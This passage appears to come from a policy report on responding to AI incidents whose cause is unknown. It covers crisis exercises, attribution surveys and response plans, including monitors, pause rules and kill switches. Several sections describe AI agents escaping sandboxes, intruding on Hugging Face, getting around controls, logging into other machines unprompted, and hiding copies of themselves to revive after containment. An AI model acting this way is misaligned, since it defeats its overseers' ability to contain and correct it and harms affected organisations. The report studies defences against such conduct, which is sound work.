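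Wijk and colleagues judged that, without AI, their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Responders in the first hours of an incident have even less time, so they should use AI mainly to find evidence that a person can check directly, such as a matching credential or a planted document, and be slower to accept an AI's account of another agent's motives.

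## Crisis exercises and survey experiments

Engineers and security staff decided how to respond to most of the AI incidents of 2026. If an AI system were involved in many deaths, heads of government would decide instead, and they would probably have to do so before forensic tests could find the cause. Evidence about how they would decide comes mainly from exercises, in which officials and experts act out a crisis, and from surveys that describe an attack and ask people how they would judge it or respond.

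### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The exercise closest to this problem is Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Players played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

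Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix changed a lot from run to run. All eleven players in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss the likely culprit, whether to take military action against a suspected state, and whether to shut down digital systems to limit the damage.

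The second turn takes place a week later. The government now knows that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

### One attack, incompatible responses

The main finding was that, in the first turn, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forcefully to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent could spread.

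The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help in containing an AI agent. If it guessed wrong and mobilised in the first turn, it would lose a week and then need China's cooperation in the second, when China would have little reason to believe its explanation.

It is unclear how many players made this mistake. The facilitator asks players to look back on their first decisions, but Smith and colleagues don't report how many favoured each response. The comparison was also mostly between hostile actors. For an ordinary malfunction, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update, responders would instead need to find the vendor and withdraw the change.

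Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This is worrying in an AI incident because responders who don't know what caused the first wave usually can't say whether there will be another.

### The no-regret steps

Since so much depended on the culprit, players looked for no-regret responses, which they would want whoever was responsible. They identified three:

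- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Making plans comes closest to a no-regret step. Isolating a data centre isn't one, because it cuts off everyone who depends on it, which is a real loss if the fault turns out to be elsewhere. It may still be the right choice, depending on how likely the centre is to be compromised and what runs there. The players were aware of such side effects and asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

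The list doesn't include preserving evidence, although that would help with the attribution players badly wanted. The exercises were two-hour discussions among people playing cabinet members, so players probably never discussed it, rather than deciding against it.

### What the players asked for

Players in every run wanted a faster way to analyse AI-enabled attacks. They wanted to find an agent's origin or owner (actor attribution) and to tell whether an attack was accidental or intentional (causal explanation). Causal explanation usually takes much longer, so a president would probably have to act knowing the agent's origin or owner but guessing whether the attack was intentional.

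Players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with AI companies to do this analysis. It would also need information about the agent's behaviour from the owners of affected networks. The company best able to analyse an agent may be the one that built it, which complicates such a partnership.

Players also wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything. This would require agreements with manufacturers, some of them foreign, and some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be physical in case the attacker had compromised the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights, since a switch that lets a government disable machines across the country is a tempting target for attackers.

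Other requests included communications that the agent couldn't have compromised, ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Ideas for attacking the agent ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

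Of the players' requests, a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, may be the most useful when the cause of an incident is uncertain. Players wanted it for coordinating against a rogue agent, but it could also help earlier, when the United States doesn't yet know whether China is the attacker or another victim. China would deny responsibility either way, so the denial would prove little, but the two governments could use the channel to exchange records that are hard to fake.

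Smith and colleagues use games to discover which facts matter in a poorly understood problem. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts picked out the questions on which decisions depended. The attacker's identity came up in all four runs, which is good evidence that it would matter. The games can't show how often real officials would blame the wrong party, because the researchers made the attacker a rogue AI every time and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Many players also had an interest in AI policy, so they may have thought of a rogue agent sooner than an ordinary cabinet would.

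### The CSIS cyber games

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) reports the results of three games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The games were about deadly cyberattacks in which AI was not the culprit. Experts from government, industry, universities and research institutes played cabinet-level leaders. At the end, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

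| Suspect | Attack | Evidence of who did it | Deaths | Said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackouts in winter | Two security firms disagree; no official assessment | A few, indirectly | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago | Low-confidence official assessment | Tens | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | High-confidence official assessment | Thousands | 8 of 9 |

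Harding and colleagues found that doubt about the attacker made responses slower and more tentative. In the Russia game, some players wanted to wait for a firm attribution. Others would have accused Russia publicly and begun to retaliate without it, because they feared that a delay would encourage further attacks. One of them said the group should be "willing to jump the gun". The more cautious players worried about persuading allies to support the use of force, and some wanted to be able to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group.

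Waiting may have been less harmful than it felt. A player with a cyber role told the group that preparing a cyber counterattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks. Investigators could use those weeks to find the culprit without delaying the counterattack. A public accusation or a troop movement could come sooner but would be much harder to take back.

In the China game, the blockade of Taiwan made players less concerned about who had poisoned the water. They were partly relying on timing, as American officials did when they suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case. The timing was a reliable clue here, because China's president orders the attack in the published scenario. The Russia scenario also identifies the true attacker before it lists the limited facts policymakers have. If the players read the whole text, they were acting out some of their uncertainty.

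The games can't isolate the effect of doubt about attribution because the researchers varied several things at once. The Iran game combined the strongest attribution with the most deaths and the weakest opponent. Its players immediately wanted military strikes, but any of those three differences could explain why. CSIS would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate their effects.

### Whether intent matters

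The CSIS players didn't ask what the attacker had intended. When the researchers raised the question, most players in all three games said intent didn't matter. This seems to contradict the RAND players' request for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

The difference probably arises because the CSIS players were dealing with states, and nobody breaches a dam by cyberattack without expecting harm. In the China game, the player acting as chief of staff argued that anyone who adds lye to drinking water knows that people will die. This is a reasonable inference about a human attacker, but an AI agent that controls a water plant could add lye because of a faulty sensor, a planted instruction, or a goal of its own. Investigators could therefore infer little about intent from the poisoned water alone.

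In January 2026 testimony to Congress, *Defense through Offense*, Harding (2026) recommended a policy based on the games. The United States would announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has destructive intent, and respond accordingly. Harding argues that muted responses have failed to deter America's adversaries. The policy would also spare officials from debating intent in the middle of a crisis, though Harding still wants to distinguish crime from hostile action by states.

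Under the policy, responders to an AI incident would settle part of the diagnosis before investigating. The policy applies to cyberattacks, but responders often don't yet know whether an incident is one. In 2011, officials mistook a burnt-out pump in Illinois for Russian sabotage, and a promise to respond forcefully would have made that error more dangerous. Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence also suggests that the best advance commitment can be to hold back after an ambiguous signal. It would be safer for responders to assume destructive intent only when deciding what to disconnect, and to require evidence of it before retaliating.

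### How people assign the cause of AI harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide responsibility between an AI system and the humans around it. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Every scenario involved hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the result.

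In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. Participants' average causality rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user. The effect size (the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across participants) was 0.78, just below the 0.8 conventionally considered large.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

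| What happened | Causality: AI / user | Effect size | Blame: AI / user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack accounts | 62.2 / 82.0 | 0.52 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 79.5 / 50.9 | 0.69 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI decided to seek power and hacked for money | 78.1 / 48.0 | 0.58 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 0.44 |

Participants clearly distinguished misuse (top row) from hacking that nobody had ordered. They barely distinguished an AI system that chose a harmful way to carry out a request from one that acted to gain power for itself. Responders would care about that difference because the two systems need different repairs. However, participants were judging responsibility, so similar ratings don't mean they would have wanted the same response.

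Participants also judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same act. An AI system that hacked on a user's orders scored 62.2 for causality, but a human who hacked on an AI system's orders scored 84.4. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI system as a tool under someone's control.

Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI system. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. Participants gave similar ratings to developers who had skipped safety tests and those who had run the tests but ignored the results.

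In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 with this description, although the user had done nothing different. The comparison is uncertain because the two ratings come from separately recruited groups, and the later group was about eight years older on average. Still, the result suggests that the way officials first describe an AI incident could affect whom the public blames.

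Participants in these experiments judged each harm after being told what each party had done, so they never had to guess whether the user had given the order. In a real incident, that would often be the main uncertainty. Participants' judgments differed greatly between misuse and the other cases, which suggests that correcting the explanation of an incident could shift blame considerably.

### How certain people want to be before retaliating

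Other experiments leave the culprit uncertain, though their suspects are states and armed groups. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between hypothetical responses to a cyberattack. The scenarios varied the suspected country, how certain the government was of the culprit, the form of retaliation and the chance of escalation. Respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the government was less certain.

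Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) puts the threshold for public support for retaliation at about 60% certainty. The threshold changed with the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents leaned more towards retaliating against China than against England. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

A higher threshold for allies can be reasonable, because wrongly punishing an ally damages a valuable relationship. Respondents would be making an error if they thought China was more likely to be guilty than the stated 50%, since an intelligence estimate should already reflect China's record. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations. Either way, an attacker would benefit from posing as a rival of the victim, as Baliga and colleagues' model also predicts.

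*Can you have it both ways*, an experiment about an unclaimed terrorist attack, argues that people in the target country tend to feel angry, which makes them confident about a culprit on limited evidence. People elsewhere are less likely to react this way, so a government could face public demands to punish a suspect whose guilt its allies still doubt.

But doubt can also prevent escalation. Jardine and Porter, in *Pick Your Poison*, found that uncertainty about the attacker reduced support for the more severe forms of retaliation. They conclude that this uncertainty is a problem for deterrence but helps to limit conflict. This restraint would be valuable when an AI incident looks like an attack by a rival state, because the incident may be an accident, with no attacker to deter.

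The scale of an attack may matter less than its attribution. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, its effects, and its covertness, meaning the timing and certainty of attribution. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale, and covertness had the largest effect. This is one reason to doubt that the death toll alone explains the aggressive response in the CSIS game about Iran.

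### When the attacker can deny it

An attacker can deny an attack even when the victim is sure who did it. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that killed or injured four soldiers and eight civilians. It was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor.

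Cadets preferred to escalate in 40.7% of cyber cases and 5.0% of armed ones, but the study's definition of escalation exaggerates the difference. An armed strike counted as escalation when it answered a cyberattack. No response to an armed attack by the Iranian army could count, because cadets could choose nothing stronger than an armed strike on Iran.

The researchers addressed this by comparing the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of the cadets' answers were escalatory, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% were escalatory, compared with 29% by chance. The effect therefore seems real but much smaller than in the headline figures.

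Cadets escalated more often after deniable attacks but retaliated less intensely. Support for an armed strike on Iran was 27% when its own army attacked and 7% when its proxy did, even though 71% of the cadets who read about the proxy thought its ties to Iran were strong. Most cadets preferred to hit the group that had carried out the attack. Many said they wanted to deter another attack without starting a larger war.

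A state that launched an AI agent could try to get the same protection by saying the agent had gone rogue. These results are only indirect evidence of how people would respond, because cadets may see a human proxy, which can be punished, very differently from software.

### Measuring wrong guesses

Respondents in these surveys lose nothing if they retaliate against an innocent country. They also read a tidy summary, which sometimes gives the government's certainty as a percentage, whereas a real cabinet would receive conflicting briefings. The cadets are closer to military life than the general public, but junior officers don't decide whether to strike Iran. Surveys like these are better at showing which details change people's preferences than at predicting a government's decision.

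Measuring how often officials misjudge a cause would require a different kind of exercise. Researchers could give many groups the same early evidence but vary the true cause among a bad software update, a hijacked agent and an agent pursuing its own goal. They could then count how many groups chose a response that fit the cause, and use a second turn to explore what the wrong choices led to. The error rate would still depend on how misleading the researchers had made the evidence.

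RAND plans further runs of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the originals could show whether better attribution changes decisions or only makes players more confident in them. Thirty two-hour runs would take 60 hours of play. With at least ten players in each, they would also need at least 300 suitable people, who would be much harder to find than the time.

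## What response plans say to do before the cause is known

Players in the RAND and CSIS exercises had to improvise, but a real response team can work from a written plan. Plans for AI incidents differ most in their instructions for the period before the cause is known. One approach is to contain the harm whatever its cause and investigate at the same time. A stricter approach is to treat a capable model's unexplained behaviour as hostile until someone shows that it isn't. A third is to presume a fault and escalate only on evidence, which is common in practice, although hardly anyone defends it in writing.

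### Contain first

Microsoft argues most clearly for containing an incident before establishing its cause. It wants one incident commander in charge, who doesn't have to be the strongest technical expert on the team. To stop the harm, the team might disable a feature, filter content or limit access.

Speed is the best argument for acting before the cause is known. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. Responders can agree to switch off a feature while they still dispute why it went wrong.

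But quick containment often works only against some causes. A filter that blocks the inputs that cause a fault will stop the fault and probably most casual misusers, but an agent stuck on a task may look for a way around it. After OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026, its agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

Microsoft advises treating quick fixes as temporary. It calls blocklists a losing proposition as a permanent solution, because adversaries adapt, and it recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair. The team keeps testing under varied conditions because a single clean test proves little. The watch period can also provide evidence about the cause. A simple fault usually comes back in the same form, so it is a less likely explanation when the behaviour returns by a new route, as it did at OpenAI on 8 July.

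### Presume the model is hostile

OpenAI adopted a limited version of the stricter rule after the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the plan in its technical report, the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on anyone arguing for an innocent explanation, but only for the decision to pause. Harding proposes a much broader rule, under which the United States would assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That assumption would also apply to decisions about retaliation.

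The case for presuming hostility is that waiting for proof favours the models that look most innocent. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, which was part of why Anthropic's diagnosis in July was milder than the one in September. If a team pauses the agent first, it doesn't have to decide whether to believe such reasoning while the agent is still running.

Pausing runs before the cause is known means that some harmless runs are paused too. As a made-up example, suppose that one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. It then flags about 111 harmless runs for each dangerous one. If staff clear nine in ten of those harmless runs within half an hour, and never clear a dangerous one by mistake, they still pause about 11 harmless runs for each dangerous one. Pausing is then worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous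 run prevents more than 11 times the harm that a needless pause causes. That condition is easy to meet for an internal experiment, but harder for a model that thousands of businesses are using.

Supporters of the rule can reply that a pause can be small. OpenAI's monitor for its own long-running agents pauses a single session, which the user can resume within seconds if the alarm was false. However, a user who wants the work finished may resume too readily.

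The rule also depends on which alerts count as severe. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier misbehaviour with the new safeguards, it judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. In one of those cases, a model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason, and it tried some that belonged to other employees. The agents that built the first message board in May had also started with a missing file. Staff who label behaviour like this as minor before they understand it are still presuming a fault.

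### Presume a fault

No developer or government seems to have published this rule as its policy for AI incidents. OpenAI's on-call staff implicitly applied it on 27 June when they advised letting the hacking test continue.

The closest thing to a public defence is an argument about the pace of development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. Anthropic was more cautious during a live investigation in July 2026, when it halted all its hacking tests on the day it began searching them for intrusions.

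In an ordinary service, there is a good case for presuming that an unexplained error is a fault rather than an attack. Most outages have mundane causes, and every halt hurts somebody. A company that treated each unexplained error as an attack would halt its service so often that it would soon be unusable. Engineers also help customers more by quickly finding and fixing the bug than by looking for an intruder.

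Evidence of an attack may arrive too late. At Natanz, the centrifuge failures looked like ordinary breakdowns for about a year. A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which signs end the presumption that the cause is innocent. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The on-call staff had evidence of at least the first two on 27 June. With such a list, they would have had to escalate even if they still believed the cause was innocent.

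Presuming a fault, with a few firm exceptions, is reasonable for the billing service in the loss table but hard to justify for a hacking test with no customers.

### RAND's recommendations and Gruetzemacher's classes

Plans for larger emergencies must specify who may order much more damaging measures. Somani and colleagues at RAND define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because this definition is based on effects, responders can apply it without knowing why the system is acting as it is.

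Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response, so they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection. Developers would write and practise escalation protocols and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and would protect employees who disclose problems. That protection could matter a great deal while the cause is unknown, because an employee who disagrees with the company's explanation may be the only dissenter who has seen the logs.

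*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches responses to specific incidents. Its framework is for catastrophic cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Some are accidents, as when trading or energy systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Others are adversarial, meaning an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

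Accidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance and designed to reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an adversary with a series of escalating steps. Officials at a higher level authorise each successive step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

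| Class | Scale | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and computing centres, with other countries' help |
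| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably belong in Class 0, if it was serious enough for the framework to cover. Gruetzemacher gives a very similar example, in which a rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware, its developer terminates it, and any further tests of the model take place somewhere more secure.

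A responder has to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before choosing a column of this table. Gruetzemacher excludes detection and verification from the framework and concedes that it doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. In one accident scenario, AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure begin to coordinate, which resembles an attack even though they have no strategic intent. Misuse has no column because an AI system that a person is directing is under that person's control.

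Responders could partly avoid the problem by combining the two approaches, stopping the system automatically, as for an accident, but restarting it only after the checks needed for an adversary. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early puts everyone back where they started. In one imagined case, a rogue system hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and revives it once the emergency measures are eased. Cautious restarts would prolong the outage after a true accident, but the safe mode Gruetzemacher suggests, in which systems at first run only for diagnosis, might shorten it.

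The plan for Class 2 has a more serious problem. Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class at roughly the damage its containment measures would do, but also wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm and an unchecked adversary would do 20. On expected loss alone, the shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of an adversary exceeds 5%, which is far below extremely high confidence.

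Some reasons for the higher bar are that the harm from cutting off power is nearly certain, the 20 is a guess, and a hostile state might fake signs of a rogue AI system to provoke a shutdown. But Gruetzemacher admits that high confidence may not come quickly, and suggests that operators may need a protocol for shutting down by default if they can't coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. That seems dangerous, because an ordinary communications failure could then help trigger the most destructive response in the plan.

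### A threshold that leaves out intent

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) address the smaller decision of when an incident needs an international response. They considered 27 possible criteria and deliberately left out the actor's intent. They argue that the decision doesn't require knowing intent and that responders can rarely determine it at triage. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's outbreak rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

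The framework is a sequence of tests. Assessors first decide whether AI helped cause the incident, state how confident they are, and check whether the incident falls within scope. They then escalate certain events even if no harm is confirmed, such as the theft of a model's weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, or a developer's loss of control. They group other incidents with those that share a root cause, and ask how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether anyone can reverse it. A near miss can still lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

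Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The 2025 espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation. The blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer led to an alert, which would be sensible whether the agent had acted alone or its operator had ordered the attack. The test was a desk exercise, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

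Even when a framework leaves out intent, its users still need to know the cause. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the framework excluded the case. A victim may face the same uncertainty in the first hours. Hugging Face, for example, could not know that a developer had lost control of the agents attacking it. Gomez and colleagues add that the developers who can see a danger first have the least reason to report it.

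Intent matters again as soon as officials start talking to other governments, as it did for the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Officials can use a threshold to decide when to contact other countries, but not to decide what to ask them for.

The plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who decides | What they need to know before acting | How they reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An incident commander | That harm is under way | Sustained testing and a watch period |
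| OpenAI since August 2026 | The teams that receive the alert, with a protocol for larger decisions | That they can't show a severe alert to be false | Approval for each type of work, under tighter restrictions |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers under their own protocols; governments coordinate | Shared criteria, still to be agreed | Not among the main recommendations |
| Gruetzemacher, for accidents | Nobody, because the cut-off is automatic | That activity has crossed a preset limit | A quick reset, after checks in safe mode |
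| Gruetzemacher, for adversaries | Officials at successively higher levels | More at each level, up to near certainty | Verification that the threat is gone |
| Gomez and colleagues | Whoever applies the tests | That AI was a factor, plus a listed danger or severe harm across borders | No procedure given |

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI concluded from the intrusion that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In its technical report, the company promises a single protocol for misalignment incidents, which will specify which teams must take part and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

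OpenAI also built a faster way to stop its models. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whereas the July shutdown of the persistent research model took ten days.

Most of the delay will now come before the decision. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin, which is still much less than the five and a half hours that responders needed on 19 July.

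Some halts are now automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that plan, training takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This is a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense, and it needs no diagnosis because the connection is unacceptable whatever its cause.

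Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle, since a breaker that let output continue when it failed would be useless against an agent that disabled it. But an ordinary bug in the safety system could then stop research across the company. OpenAI can accept this for experiments more easily than it could for a product that hospitals use.

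The conditions for restarting work have changed as much as the halt itself. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests once it had repaired the server. After the intrusion, it reviewed each type of work separately, with limits on network access and requirements for monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, affected work stayed paused until staff had moved it to environments that met a higher security standard.

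In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to eventually produce a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such documentation would have made the 7 July restart harder to approve, because someone would have had to explain why the agents had attacked the server.

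OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These tests give better evidence of whether the defences work than repairing a server and leaving it untested, but they can find only the routes that the testing models are able and willing to look for.

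Monitoring under the new approach takes a lot of computing, about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models, according to The Next Web. The article also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who is concerned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. The rule for pausing partly addresses this concern because staff don't have to identify the motive before they stop the run, but the monitor still has to detect something.

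### When reporting duties begin

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to know whether an incident was malfunction, misuse or adversarial AI action before reporting it. The duty to report depends mostly on whether the incident caused harm. Gomez and colleagues find that all four of the EU's categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

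The EU AI Act does require part of a causal explanation. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires reporting "without undue delay".

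California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, counts as such an incident even without confirmed harm. Developers need to know something about what the model was doing to apply this category, so a developer that assumes the cause was a fault may conclude that it has nothing to report.

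The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much could fall outside these definitions. It injured nobody and did not approach the billion dollars of damage that California uses as one measure of catastrophe. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but METR and Redwood's researchers saw very few plans to hide from humans. The main model was also for internal research, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with both laws, applies mainly to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

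Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger, which would avoid most of these arguments. Before releasing a model, developers would write a "national security case" explaining why it doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, the agency would coordinate containment if necessary, and the investigation of the cause would follow.

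An escape from a sandbox weakens the claim that the sandbox is secure, whether a bug, an attacker or the agent's own goal caused it. Ortega models the regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count some near misses as incidents. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it too would have excluded the internal model behind most of the intrusion. It would also produce many reports about small weaknesses, and an understaffed agency might overlook the serious ones.

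### Asking a foreign government before accusing it

If the evidence points abroad, the victim's government could use a technical channel to the other government before making any public accusation. Engineers on both sides would exchange limited evidence while their leaders avoided naming a culprit. This plan is more specific than the general back channel to China that RAND's players wanted, because it sets an order of events. The governments would have to set up the channel before any crisis, since neither will trust a new one during an attack.

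OpenAI and Hugging Face matched stolen credentials and a storage account without having to agree on motive. This suggests that governments' engineers could compare hashes of malicious files and stolen access keys. Matching hashes would show that two governments had found the same file or key, without either handing it over.

A guilty government could use the channel to learn what the victim knows, destroy the remaining evidence and deny everything, so the victim has a strong reason to copy the evidence first and limit what it shares. Because the government could be lying, a report that nothing matches should count for little, while a match would be much stronger evidence. An innocent government has a reason to look for a match, because a runaway agent that has used its networks may still be on them.

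The other difficulty is delay, because public anger makes it harder for a victim to stay silent. In the blame model of Edwards and colleagues, this leads the victim to accuse on weaker evidence. The two governments could agree in advance to make no accusations for a short period, perhaps two days, after which either could speak. The victim would keep isolating machines and replacing credentials during that time, so only the accusation would be delayed.

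### What a needless halt costs

All of these plans depend on estimating the harm from stopping, but nobody seems to have directly measured what happens when someone wrongly halts a widely used AI system. The best evidence comes from software failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update led hospitals to cancel appointments, and NotPetya disrupted the Heritage Valley health system for about a week.

A deliberate halt should do less damage than either. It doesn't corrupt the computers, and operators can give warning, exempt hospitals, or lift the halt when the evidence changes. Those advantages disappear if the halt extends to networks or power. Gruetzemacher argues that losing digital infrastructure for days could break supply chains, and that power cuts could stop life-support equipment. These arguments are about what could happen, and they include no estimate of how many people a mistaken shutdown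 would harm.

OpenAI's shutdown delayed only its own research, but halting a public model would also stop its customers' work. If needless halts were frequent, some customers would probably switch to open-weight models on their own machines, leaving the developer less able to contain a real emergency.

The effect on people's willingness to raise an alarm is even less certain. Microsoft tells teams that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, whereas a delay can do severe harm, and it wants staff to feel safe raising a concern early. Unnecessary escalation does little harm when it means asking a colleague to look at a strange log, but it can do much more when an unresolved alert leads to a halt within the hour. An employee who once stopped an important project for nothing might hesitate the next time, and responders who have dismissed many false alarms may dismiss the next alarm too quickly.

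Companies could weaken the first effect by letting anyone raise a concern but making someone else responsible for the halt. Automatic monitors also help, since no employee has to be blamed for a false alert, but they don't reduce responders' fatigue. OpenAI could now collect some of the missing evidence by recording how many of its pauses prove needless, how long they last, and whether staff clear alerts faster after a run of false ones.

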